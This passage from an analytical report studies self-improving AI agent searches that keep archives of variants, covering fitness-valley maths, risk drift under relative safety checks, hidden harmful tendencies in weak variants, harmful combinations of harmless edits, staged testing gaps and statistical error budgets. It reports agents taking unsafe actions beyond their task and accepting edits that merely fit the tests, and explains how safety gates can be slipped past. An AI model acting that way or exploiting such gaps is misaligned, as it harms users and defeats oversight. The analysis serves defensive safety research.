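| Metropolis | between n × e^(αd₁(1−1/ℓ₁)) and n × e^(αd₁(1+1/ℓ₁)), plus n × ℓ₂ |

The first result holds if the whole valley is no longer than √n/4. The other two require at least two steps on each slope, and each step must be large enough, relative to β or α, for the algorithm to climb reliably. The SSWM result also requires N to be a large enough constant. Under these conditions, the elitist algorithm's time grows exponentially with the valley's length, while the times for SSWM and Metropolis depend mainly on its depth. SSWM and Metropolis take about m times as long to cross a chain of m such valleys, each ending higher than it began, as to cross one.

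A valley of effective length 3 on 100 bits shows the size of the difference. It is too long for the first theorem, which would allow only 2.5 steps in total, but the jump is easy to calculate directly. The (1+1) EA has to flip three particular bits and leave the other 97 alone:

(1/100)³ × (99/100)⁹⁷ = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷

That is one success in about 2.65 million attempts. A fourth step would raise the figure to about 260 million.

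For Metropolis, let the path go down two steps and come up above the starting height on the third. If the algorithm accepts each downward step with probability q when it comes up, the expected number of evaluations is

100 × (2/q² + 3/q + 1)

With q at 1 in 10, this comes to about 23,000 evaluations, which makes walking more than 100 times faster than jumping. With q at 1 in 100 it is about 2 million, close to the elitist figure, and with q at 1 in 1,000 it is 200 million. Walking is therefore better than jumping in a shallow valley but worse in a deep, narrow one.

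### Where accepting worse solutions does not help

The result for Metropolis depends on every point on the path having exactly one neighbour ahead and one behind, which is unusual. Good solutions to real problems tend to have many more ways to get worse than to get better. In *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) criticise these valleys as essentially one-dimensional problems designed to show a difference between algorithms.

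Doerr and colleagues studied Cliff functions, where fitness rises with the number of ones in the string, drops once near the end and then rises again to the best solution. They proved that even at the best possible temperature, Metropolis is slower than the (1+1) EA on most of these functions, although it has to accept a worse solution only once.

A version with 100 bits shows why. Fitness equals the number of ones up to 97, falls to 95.5 at 98 ones, and rises to 97.5 at 100. After Metropolis moves from the peak at 97 ones to 98, 98 of the 100 possible flips lead back to the peak and only two lead forward. Raising the temperature makes the first step easier, but it also makes the algorithm drift toward fewer ones. At the best temperature, it needs about 3 million evaluations to get from the old peak to the optimum. The (1+1) EA again has to flip three particular bits at once, which takes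 2.65 million evaluations. If it flips each bit with probability 3/100 instead of 1/100, it needs only about 710,000.

Jump functions are even harder, because fitness everywhere inside the valley increases toward the old peak. According to *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local Optima* (2023), Metropolis has at least a constant probability of needing exponential time on these functions at any temperature. Simple elitist algorithms need about n^d evaluations to cross a valley of width d, which is slow but manageable when d is small.

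A larger population does not automatically help a search cross a fitness valley. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, 2021) compares two algorithms that keep μ parents and produce λ children in each round. The first chooses the next parents from both parents and children, so it never loses its best solution. The second discards all the parents. On jump functions, discarding the parents gave no significant advantage for any reasonable settings. If λ is less than about 2.7 times μ, selection in the second algorithm is too weak and the search takes exponential time. If λ is larger, the second algorithm rarely loses good solutions for long and behaves much like the first.

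Doerr describes exceptions, such as an earlier version of Cliff with a very wide valley, where discarding parents reduces the time from at least n^(n/4) to a polynomial. But the proven bound is n²⁵, which is far too slow for practical use, and he suspects that real problems are more like jump functions. These results fit the poor performance of the DGM run without an archive.

### What changes when nothing dies out

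An archive keeps the best variant, as an elitist search does, but also keeps worse variants available as parents, so the search can explore a valley without losing the peak. This is closest to tunnelling, where most of the population stays on the peak while a few individuals explore, except that the explorers in an archive cannot go extinct.

Populations split into small groups are a partial biological parallel to an archive. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that splitting a population can speed up valley crossing considerably if each group is small enough for sequential fixation. Under the best conditions, the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest group. An archive goes further because it keeps each variant permanently, so no variant has to outcompete others to survive.

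None of these papers analyses an archive, so the calculations below are new and rest on simple assumptions. The first uses the length-3 valley again, with a search that flips one bit at a time, stores each new point on the path once and picks parents uniformly at random. Finding the first valley point takes 100 evaluations on average. Finding the second takes another 200, because the search now picks the right parent only half the time, and reaching the far side takes another 300. The total is 600, however deep the valley is. Metropolis often goes back and has to repeat its downward steps, whereas a search with an archive has to find each step only once.

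The valley's depth matters again if the search prefers parents with high scores. Suppose each downward step cuts a variant's weight in parent selection to a tenth, just as Metropolis accepts one downward step in ten. The archive search then takes about 12,000 evaluations, which makes it only about twice as fast as Metropolis. The search therefore has to give weak variants a reasonable chance of becoming parents, as well as storing every variant.

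The DGM's formula does this fairly well, because its weights level off for weak variants and fall as a variant has more children. If the starting peak scores 50 per cent and the two valley points score 40 and 30, the formula gives a total of about 700 evaluations, close to the total for uniform choice. A variant at 30 per cent has about a quarter of the weight of one at 50 per cent with the same number of children, and a variant that solves nothing has about a seventy-fifth.

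The effect of a drop in score also depends on the starting score, because the midpoint of the DGM's formula is fixed. A fall from 20 to 10 per cent cuts a variant's weight by 62 per cent, while a fall from 80 to 70 per cent cuts it by about 8 per cent.

### How long a variant waits to become a parent

The valley example is favourable to the archive because it contains only three variants. A real archive also fills up with variants that lead nowhere, and each one takes some of the draws. Suppose the search stores a variant when the archive reaches size m, picks parents uniformly and stores every child. The probability that it has still not picked this variant when the archive reaches size M is

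(1 − 1/m) × (1 − 1/(m+1)) × … × (1 − 1/(M−1)) = (m − 1)/(M − 1)

When M is twice m, this is just under one half, so a variant has about an even chance of being chosen by the time the archive has doubled. A variant stored tenth reaches those odds when the archive holds 20 variants, but one stored thousandth doesn't reach them until it holds 2,000.

The DGM discards about half of its children, so its archive takes about twice as many draws to double. Under uniform choice, this raises the chance that a given member is drawn at least once during a doubling from one half to about three quarters.

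Its preference for high scores has the opposite effect. Suppose every other variant scores 50 per cent and has no children, which is the strongest competition possible if nothing scores higher. If every child is stored, a variant at 45 per cent has an even chance of having been selected by the time the archive has grown 2.5-fold. For the same chance, the archive has to grow 3.6-fold for a variant at 40 per cent and 18-fold for one at 30 per cent. In practice, other variants have children, which lowers their weight, so a low-scoring variant tends to be selected sooner.

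An intermediate variant may have to be selected more than once before one of its children crosses the valley. If the search chooses parents uniformly from the archive, it selects a given variant only about 0.7 more times, on average, each time the archive doubles. If one child in ten would cross the valley, the archive would have to grow about a thousandfold before a single intermediate had an even chance of producing a child that crosses.

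Its descendants make this less of a problem, because a child that keeps the first edit can also supply the second. Draws from the whole clade, meaning the variant and all its descendants, therefore count. Under uniform choice, a clade that starts as one variant among m gets 1/m of all later draws on average, however large the archive becomes, because descendants make up for the original variant's shrinking share. Individual clades vary widely around this average. Some grow large, and others never get beyond their first member.

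### An approval does not expire

In the biological example, a mutation that reduces fitness by 5 per cent rarely survives for more than about 20 generations, because selection removes it even if nobody notices the harm. An archive has no such process. A variant that passes a storage gate early in the run can still become a parent at the end, so its approval stays in force unless someone revokes it.

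Suppose a gate wrongly passes the tenth variant in a run that ends with 40. If the search chooses parents uniformly at random and stores every child, that variant has a 77 per cent chance of becoming a parent, and its clade contains four variants on average by the end. If the gate wrongly passes the second variant instead, the average is 20, or half the archive. Early approvals therefore matter more than late ones, but developers usually have the least experience of what can go wrong at the start of a search.

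A low score does not cancel the approval either, because the DGM can still select even its weakest variants. If developers later find a better safety test, variants that passed the old one remain eligible until someone runs the new test on them and removes those that fail.

A gate that rejects too many variants can slow the search. If the gate blocks both valley points in the length-3 example, the search can no longer cross the valley through the archive and has to make all three changes at once. This raises the expected time from 600 evaluations to 2.65 million if the search mutates like the (1+1) EA. The example is extreme because the path has no detours, but it shows how a gate can make an archive search behave like an elitist one.

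### Language models do not mutate at random

All these waiting times are based on random changes, but the DGM aims each change at a weakness diagnosed by a language model. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis prompt also rules out changes such as open-ended loops and fixes that suit only one repository. About half of the children still worked, a rate that random edits to source code could hardly achieve.

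Directed changes can make a valley shorter or remove it. In the search tool example, a competent model that changed the output format would probably update the code that reads it in the same edit, whereas a random search has to find the two changes separately. The length of a valley therefore depends on which model writes the edits, and a stronger model may be able to cross in one edit a valley that takes a weaker model several.

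If a model makes only the first change, the second becomes more likely than it would be under random mutation, because the child's failures appear in its log and the next diagnosis may identify the missing part. But the model may instead repair the failure by undoing the first change, which returns the lineage to where it started, like the reversals in Nelson and Grishin's simulated proteins.

Unlike random bit flips, which eventually produce any change, a language model may keep proposing the same few ideas and never suggest the one that is needed. Picking the right parent more often would not help then. Nobody has measured these probabilities for self-improving agents, so the formulas cannot predict how many iterations a DGM-like system needs to cross a given valley. The doubling result is less affected, because it depends on how the search stores variants and picks parents, not on how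 good the edits are.

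## When can every step pass and the endpoint still be unsafe?

A gate that tests every variant against a fixed limit and never makes a mistake would catch an unsafe endpoint however the search reached it, because the endpoint of a lineage is itself a variant. With such a gate, nobody would need to study lineages or fitness valleys to keep a search safe. But a real gate can easily fail to meet these conditions.

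### Why a perfect check would be enough

Let r(v) be the true risk of a variant v, meaning how often it causes harm in use, and let L be the highest acceptable risk. The argument needs four premises:

- The starting variant's risk is at most L.
- The gate runs the full set of tests on every complete variant before the search stores it.
- The gate passes a variant only if that variant's own risk is at most L.
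- A variant has the same risk in use as in the tests, and this risk does not change after approval.

The proof is by induction, and only its application to archives is new here. The archive starts with one variant, which is within the limit L. Suppose that every variant in the archive is within the limit after k iterations. The next iteration adds at most one child, and only if the child's own risk is at most L, so every variant is still within the limit after k + 1 iterations. Every variant the archive ever holds is therefore within the limit, including the one the developers finally choose.

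The proof uses neither the parent's risk nor any score, so it covers lineages with any number of fitness valleys.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a single chain of versions. Its gate accepts a change only when fresh test results show that the new version scores higher than its predecessor on a measure of usefulness. If the system changes only through this gate, and the measure stays the same, usefulness never falls from one version to the next, except with a small probability that the developers choose in advance. The same reasoning would work for risk if the gate allowed no increase in risk at all, because each version would then be no riskier than its predecessor, and so no riskier than the first version.

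*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether updates that pass separately stay safe when combined. The induction does not solve this, because it assumes that the gate tests complete variants.

### Score and risk are separate values

Every variant has both a score and a risk, and risk can rise, fall or stay the same along a fitness valley.

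Results from existing agents support treating capability and safety separately. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes 12 cases that test whether an agent can finish a job without unsafe side effects. The model with the highest capability score, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 out of 100 on these cases, while GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. Twelve cases are too few to rank models reliably, but the failures suggest why a capable agent can be less safe. Some agents gathered more information than the job required, passed it between services or changed files that were meant to last.

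### Small permitted increases add up

A relative check can let risk build up past the acceptable limit because it compares each variant's risk with its parent's instead of with a fixed limit. Suppose the starting variant has a risk of 1 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is 5 per cent, and the gate lets each child be up to one percentage point riskier than its parent. If every child is one point riskier, the risk reaches 5 per cent in the fourth generation and 6 per cent in the fifth. The gate passes all five variants, although the fifth is over the limit.

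With a starting risk r₀ and a tolerance ε, the risk after k modifications can reach

r₀ + kε

and it can exceed the limit once k is greater than (L − r₀)/ε. Halving the tolerance to half a point only delays this from the fifth child to the ninth. Developers cannot simply set the tolerance to zero either, because test results are noisy and a zero tolerance could reject up to half of the children that are exactly as safe as their parents.

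Five modifications is an ordinary length for a lineage. If a search picks each parent uniformly at random and stores every child, the fortieth variant is on average 4.3 modifications from the start.

Risk does not have to rise at every step, but it is more likely to rise if risky behaviour also improves the score, for example because an agent finishes more tasks when it skips confirmations. Gong and colleagues propose measuring this effect by comparing the average risk of all proposed changes with the average risk of those that the search selects. In their example, two proposals are equally likely, and one causes harm in 10 per cent of runs and the other in 30 per cent, so their average risk is 20 per cent. If the search always selects the riskier proposal, selection alone adds 10 percentage points of risk.

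Drift can occur even when the score improves at every step, so it does not require a fitness valley. A valley can make drift worse by adding steps. A search that crosses a valley in three modifications gets three allowances instead of the one it would get for a single jump.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of drift bio-creep. A trial meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one lets the new drug be worse by a small margin. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, the approved drugs can get steadily worse.

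In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues simulated several possible rules for a program that diagnoses a disease. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other.

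In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each proposal. Every proposal was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs. Approval counts include the first version, and each pair of percentages gives specificity, then sensitivity.

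| Policy | What it compares a new version with | Approvals, steady decline | Final accuracy, steady decline | Final accuracy, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, it keeps the first version | 1.0 | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 9.9 | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 2.2 | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 2.0 | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

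Under steady decline, Reset lost about seven points on both measures, more than the margin allowed in any single step. This is pure drift, because the simulated manufacturer never proposed a version that was unacceptable compared with the current one.

Comparing everything with the first version prevented most of this loss but did worse in the second simulation. Once the software had improved, a new version could be much worse than the current one and still beat the original. Baseline approved 43 versions there, against fewer than four for Reset. BAC, which also limits the expected number of bad approvals, did well in both simulations. (A fifth policy, BABR, which can earn back some of its error allowance, gave almost the same results. The sixth, Blind, approved everything.)

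BAC's caution slowed improvement somewhat. When every proposal was four points better on both measures, BAC and Reset ended at about the same accuracy, but average accuracy over the run was 75.3 per cent for BAC and 77 per cent for Reset.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error guarantees for these policies hold only if patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC ended at about 63 per cent on both measures, while the first version scored 77 per cent.

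Drift also occurs outside simulations, as in the clearance of medical devices. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called its predicate. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one chain of these clearances. In 2005, the FDA cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders as equivalent to a 1995 system that tests for illicit drugs. In 2008, it cleared a test for a tumour's origin as equivalent to that software. All three use a computer to compare samples with a database, but an error has very different consequences in each.

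The chain also depends on a safe starting point. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards, so any fault in the predicate can carry over. The article cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices name a recalled predicate.

### A weak variant can hide a dangerous tendency

Many kinds of harm require some skill. An agent that tries to send private data to a stranger does no damage if it can't work the email tool. A simple model of this is

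observed harm = tendency × competence

where tendency is the chance that a variant attempts something harmful when it has the opportunity, and competence is the chance that it succeeds at what it attempts. The lineage below has invented values. Its score is the same as its competence, so X and Y form a fitness valley.

| Variant | Tendency | Competence | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, the start | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
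| X | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Y | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Z | 20% | 80% | 16% |

An absolute check with a limit of 5 per cent passes the first three agents and stops only Z. But the modification that produced Z only restored competence, and a reviewer who read it would find nothing wrong. The dangerous modification, from W to X, made the tendency 20 times as large but passed because it also broke most of the agent's abilities.

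X and Y therefore stay in the archive as possible parents. Any child that inherits their tendency will fail the check once its competence exceeds 25 per cent, so the search may keep producing variants that fail. If the check sometimes passes variants that should fail, each such child increases the chance that at least one gets through.

Y can also become dangerous without further modification. Its competence depends partly on the language model it runs on, which developers often replace. When Zhang and colleagues switched the DGM's best variant from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent. If a new model raised Y's competence to 80 per cent and left its tendency unchanged, its observed harm would rise from 4 to 16 per cent. Y would have passed every check, but the premise that risk stays the same after approval would be false.

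This requires a valley only if competence is already above 25 per cent, the highest level at which a tendency of 20 per cent stays under the limit. The DGM's first variant solved 20 per cent of its problems, so a search that starts there could acquire the tendency without any drop in score. W, at 40 per cent competence, could not, because the same tendency would have produced harm of 8 per cent and failed the check. Once a lineage has become competent, a large rise in tendency can pass this check only if competence falls at the same time.

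### Evidence from phone and robot agents

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested for this effect in agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments from real phone use when the next action could cause harm. In one, a user has asked for a song and a payment screen for a subscription appears. An agent could act safely by asking the user, act unsafely by paying, or do something irrelevant, such as tapping elsewhere.

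One agent, AutoGLM 9B, acted unsafely at 9.5 per cent of these moments and safely at 19 per cent. The rest of the time it did nothing relevant. Seed 2.0 Pro acted unsafely at 14.2 per cent and safely at 59.2 per cent. With a 10 per cent limit on unsafe actions, AutoGLM would pass and Seed would fail, even though AutoGLM chose the unsafe option in a third of the cases where it did anything relevant, compared with a fifth for Seed. If AutoGLM acted as often as Seed without choosing any better, its rate of unsafe actions would be about 24 per cent.

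Across eight agents, general ability on phone tasks correlated strongly with doing something relevant (0.91) but only weakly with choosing safely (0.24). Eight agents is a small sample, but an experiment gave a consistent result. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent, while the rate of irrelevant actions rose from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent. These averages imply that about 20 per cent of relevant actions were unsafe with screenshots and about 18 per cent without. Most of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from the loss of competence, as the simple model predicts.

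*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) shows the reverse, with harm increasing alongside competence. It tested coding agents on physical tasks, and no model refused a harmful instruction or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72 per cent of episodes at low reasoning effort, 75 per cent at medium and 94 per cent at high.

However, more capable models are not always more dangerous. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent caused damage on seven of 20 tasks when it ran on the smallest model and on one when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The models also differed in their training, so capability may not explain the difference. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) compared two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both highly capable, and found one robustly safe and the other prone to severe failures.

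Some stronger models may cause less damage because better safety training has lowered their tendency to act harmfully. A search that edits only the scaffold doesn't get this benefit because the model stays frozen. The simple model of harm also leaves out accidents, such as deleting the wrong file, which should become less common as competence grows.

A gate can correct for a variant's weakness by dividing observed harm by competence to estimate its tendency. This gives 20 per cent for X, Y and Z, so a limit on the estimate would stop the lineage at X. Tang and colleagues similarly report the share of safe choices among relevant actions only. A weak variant needs more tests, because most of its attempts fail and reveal little about its tendency.

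### Two harmless edits can be harmful together

Some gates examine only the modification, for example by asking a language model to review the changed lines. Because these gates don't test the complete variant, they can miss harm that arises only when two edits are combined.

Suppose one change makes an agent save its passwords in a notes file so that it can log in faster. Ten changes later, another makes the agent attach its notes to every public bug report. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they publish the passwords. A reviewer who sees only the later change has no reason to object.

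*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that making each part safe doesn't rule out this problem. Three capabilities are enough to show why. If a forbidden capability requires both of the others, an agent with only one of those is safe, but two agents with a different one each can gain the forbidden capability by combining their abilities.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the DGM's, looked for such failures in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They generated the updates with established methods, without an attacker, and ran every agent on the same language model, Qwen3-32B. For each pair of updates, they tested the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. They counted a pair only if the original agent and both single-update versions were safe,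 and neither update alone made the agent less useful.

| Benchmark | Pairs that qualified | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe. A gate that tested all pairs would have missed these.

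The rates depend heavily on how the team chose the pairs, so they don't show how common such failures are in practice. But even the lowest rate would matter in a long lineage. Ten modifications form 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, the lineage would have about an even chance of containing at least one.

Testing the complete variant helps because it contains all its inherited edits, but the tests may never trigger the dangerous combination. In the password example, a test would have to make the agent log in somewhere and later file a bug report. In the comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, retesting the whole agent after each update left 12 of the 43 unsafe pairs. Checking every action as the agent ran left only one, but added 80 to 140 seconds per task.

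Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. Ten stored versions each of memory, of prompts and skills, and of tools give 1,300 pairs and triples across these components, and each new version adds 120. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead built a monitor that predicts which combinations could matter and checks them only when an agent is about to use them. It examined 20 to 34 per cent of actions, and three of the 43 failures remained.

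Two edits can be harmful in combination even if each one raises the score, so this harm does not require a fitness valley. If the first edit lowers the score, an archive makes the harm more likely because it can keep the lower-scoring version for later edits to build on. This is also how an archive helps a search find useful combinations.

### Low scorers may skip the full test

In the DGM's staged testing, only variants that score above 40 per cent and rank in the top two are tested on the last 140 SWE-bench problems. If developers ran safety tests in the same stages, most variants would never take the full set, so the premise that they all do would be false.

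Even a perfectly accurate test cannot detect a behaviour it doesn't trigger. Suppose a modification makes an agent overwrite data files that exist only in software projects outside the first 60 problems. A variant with this fault could pass every test it takes, enter the archive and become a parent.

If an agent has a fault that only the full test can reveal, the fault goes undetected until a descendant scores well enough to take that test. A check that compares the descendant with its parent would then attribute the fault to the latest modification, because the parent's record is clean. By then, the fault may have spread to much of the clade.

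The full test would usually catch the fault in the highest-scoring variant. Developers could still release an unsafe endpoint if they chose a different variant, perhaps because it was cheaper to run. For example, a variant that scores 45 per cent but ranks third has never been given the full test.

As with hidden tendencies, this can happen without a valley. Every variant skips the full test until the search passes 40 per cent, so a run that starts at 20 per cent has a long unprotected period even if its scores never fall. After that, a dip in score can exempt a variant whose parent took the full test. The exemption is most harmful for the weakest variants, because their incompetence already hides some of the harm they would otherwise cause.

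Developers could give every variant the same safety tests, whatever its score. At the DGM's prices, 140 more problems would cost about $800 per variant, or about $33,000 for an archive of 40, which is more than the $22,000 cost of the whole run. Safety tests might be cheaper than coding problems, but the comparison shows why developers are tempted to test in stages.

### A gate can also block a safe endpoint

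A gate that catches every risky variant can still block a lineage that leads to a safe and much better one. Suppose a safe variant that scores 40 per cent gains a tool that can run any command on the computer. The child scores 35 per cent because it uses the tool badly, and its risk is 8 per cent. A later modification would restrict the tool to the project folder and explain how to use it, raising the score to 60 per cent and cutting the risk to 1 per cent. A storage gate with a 5 per cent risk limit rejects the first child, so the search never reaches the improved variant by this route.

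The order of modifications can matter. In the earlier example, Z had a tendency of 20 per cent and a competence of 80 per cent. If a modification first lowered Y's tendency to 1 per cent, its observed harm would fall to 0.2 per cent. A second modification could then raise competence to 80 per cent, which would bring observed harm to 0.8 per cent. Both variants would pass, whereas raising Y's competence first would produce Z, which would fail. The safe order is impossible with the command tool, because nobody can restrict a tool that does not yet exist. The search would have to add the tool and the restriction in one modification.

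Engineers face the same problem when they tune a machine that must never enter a dangerous state. A standard algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a setting known to be safe and tries only settings it can confidently predict are safe. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) explains that such a search can at best explore the safe region connected to its starting point. *BOATS* (2024) gives an example with two safe regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting is 14, but a search that starts in the first region never reaches it because the settings between the two regions are unsafe.

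Starting from several places can help. In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), one evolutionary method found the best solution even when the safe regions were separate, if some of its starting points were in the right areas. Developers could similarly start an archive with several independently written and tested agents instead of one.

Another remedy is to let the search enter risky regions under protection. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for training robots, looks for separate safe regions by trying new settings with a tested backup controller ready to take over. Developers of a self-improving agent could likewise keep a risky variant in a strict sandbox, let it produce children there, and apply the 5 per cent limit only at release. The variant with the unrestricted command tool would then stay in the archive long enough to produce its safer child. The drawback is that a variant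 with a known risk runs during the search and writes its descendants' code.

This error does not require a fitness valley either, since a risky ancestor can have a high score. But when a variant looks both risky and weak, developers have little reason to make an exception for it. The published DGM experiments recorded no safety scores, so nobody knows how many ancestors of the best variants a strict gate would have rejected.

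## How fast do testing errors add up over a run?

Errors add up with the number of variants a gate tests, so the length of the winning lineage understates the risk. Suppose one new variant in ten is unsafe and the gate has a false acceptance rate of 2 per cent, meaning that it passes 2 per cent of unsafe variants. The chance that a given test lets an unsafe variant through is then 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 500. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n tests is

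1 − (1 − 0.002)^n

This comes to about 2 per cent for a lineage of 10 variants, but 26 per cent for an archive built from 150 tests.

The lower figure would be right for a lineage that someone picked before the tests. A search picks its winner afterwards, from everything the gate let through. If risky behaviour raises the score, the search will tend to pick a lineage in which the gate made a mistake. (Errors on close relatives may also coincide, which the formula ignores.)

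To keep the chance of accepting any unsafe variant below 5 per cent over 150 tests, without knowing how many variants are unsafe, developers need a false acceptance rate of 0.05/150, or 1 in 3,000, per test. Suppose "unsafe" means causing harm in at least 5 per cent of runs, and a variant passes if it completes a fixed number of runs without any harm. With 77 runs the false acceptance rate is at most 2 per cent, and with 157 it is below 1 in 3,000. Roughly doubling the number of runs cuts the maximum false acceptance rate by a factor of about 60, but it also rejects more safe variants. A variant that causes harm in 1 per cent of runs would pass the shorter test 46 per cent of the time and the longer one only 21 per cent.

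### Picking the best of many noisy results

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, as the DGM's Polyglot results showed. If a search tests 40 equally good variants on 60 problems each, the highest score will exceed their true success rate by about 13 percentage points on average.

Choosing the variant with the lowest measured risk can also make it look safer than it is. If 40 variants each cause harm in 5 per cent of runs, and developers test each one 100 times, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one variant causes harm no more than once in its tests. In that case, developers who release the variant with the lowest measured risk would report a rate of 1 per cent or less, although the true rate is 5 per cent. A fresh test of the chosen variant removes this bias, unless developers keep switching to another variant until one passes.

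Keeping an archive does not stop a search from accepting changes that fit the tests better than the task. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this can happen in searches that keep the best variant, keep an archive or balance several objectives, because they all select on measured results.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, measured how often an agent accepts useless edits when it keeps every change that raises its score on the same 40 problems. Small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts. In one set of runs, no large improvement was available, yet the agents accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 separate problems, 72 to 100 per cent of those edits brought no gain, and the smallest model ended about five points worse. Useless edits often raise the score by chance. If two equally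 good versions get different results on ten problems, the new one scores higher 38 per cent of the time.

ZayxShawn's alternative treats each decision as a series of bets. The gate starts with a total of 1 and runs both versions on the same problems. It multiplies the total by 1.5 when only the new version solves a problem (a win) and by 0.5 when only the old one does (a loss), and accepts the edit if the total reaches 20. If the edit is useless, the total does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test is anytime-valid, meaning that developers can check the total after every problem and stop at any point without raising the error rate. An edit passes with eight wins and no losses, or with ten wins and one loss.

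In the same runs, this gate accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. In other runs, where one large improvement was available, it accepted that improvement every time and nothing else. But as ZayxShawn acknowledges, the 5 per cent limit applies to each edit separately, so the gate could still accept an average of seven or eight out of 150 useless edits.

### A risk budget for the whole run

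Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM), the framework of Wu and colleagues, limits the error over the whole run instead. Developers set a risk budget δ, the total probability of wrong approvals that they will allow, and each test uses up part of it. In SGM a wrong approval, or false commitment, means accepting a change that does not improve the system. One possible schedule gives the kth test an error limit of

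α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget δ of 5 per cent, the first test gets a limit of 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the tenth 0.045. The limits never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel. Developers who know they will run 150 tests can instead give each an equal limit of 0.033 per cent, which is higher than under the first scheme from the twelfth test on.

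The proof uses the union bound, which holds that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the kth test makes a false commitment with probability at most α_k, the chance of any false commitment in the run is at most

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

This holds even when errors are not independent, such as when related variants wrongly pass the gate for the same reason. It also covers every accepted version at once, so developers can pick any of them later without adding to the risk of a wrong approval.

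But each test must keep its own error limit whatever happened earlier in the run, so developers must finalize the candidate before drawing its test problems, and draw fresh problems for each test. Fresh random draws from a fixed pool also work, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. Failed tests also use up the error budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Developers must keep the budget record, like the gate's rules, outside the code that variants can edit.

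The betting test fits this scheme because the kth candidate passes when its total reaches 1/α_k. For the tenth candidate that is 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row at ZayxShawn's stakes. For the 150th it is about 450,000, which takes 33. (SGM usually combines several stakes.)

A stricter limit is therefore affordable when the improvement is large. Small improvements are much harder to confirm. For a simple test with a fixed number of problems n, Wu and colleagues show that a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if

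n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

With this method, a 90 per cent chance of confirming a five-point gain requires about 9,500 problems for the first test, 14,700 for the tenth and 21,000 for the 150th. Even confirming the DGM's whole rise from 20 to 50 per cent would take about 260 problems at the first test's limit. Better tests need fewer problems, but the DGM usually had only 60.

Wu and colleagues also used SGM to train an image classifier, basing each decision on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 points and rejected the next one, which had no measurable effect. Each comparison took about half a minute. At the DGM's prices, testing one variant on 25,000 SWE-bench problems would cost about $146,000.

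### What the budget added in simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that calculates integrals numerically. The program had seven settings, from coarse to fine, and its performance was the share of 36 problems it solved within a given error tolerance. They knew the exact performance of every setting, so they could recognise each false commitment. In each of 2,000 simulated runs per tolerance, the search proposed 40 changes to the setting. Screening compared the current and proposed settings on eight randomly drawn problems, and the stricter policies then used up to 1,024 more.

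| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a false commitment | Final performance | Comparisons per run |
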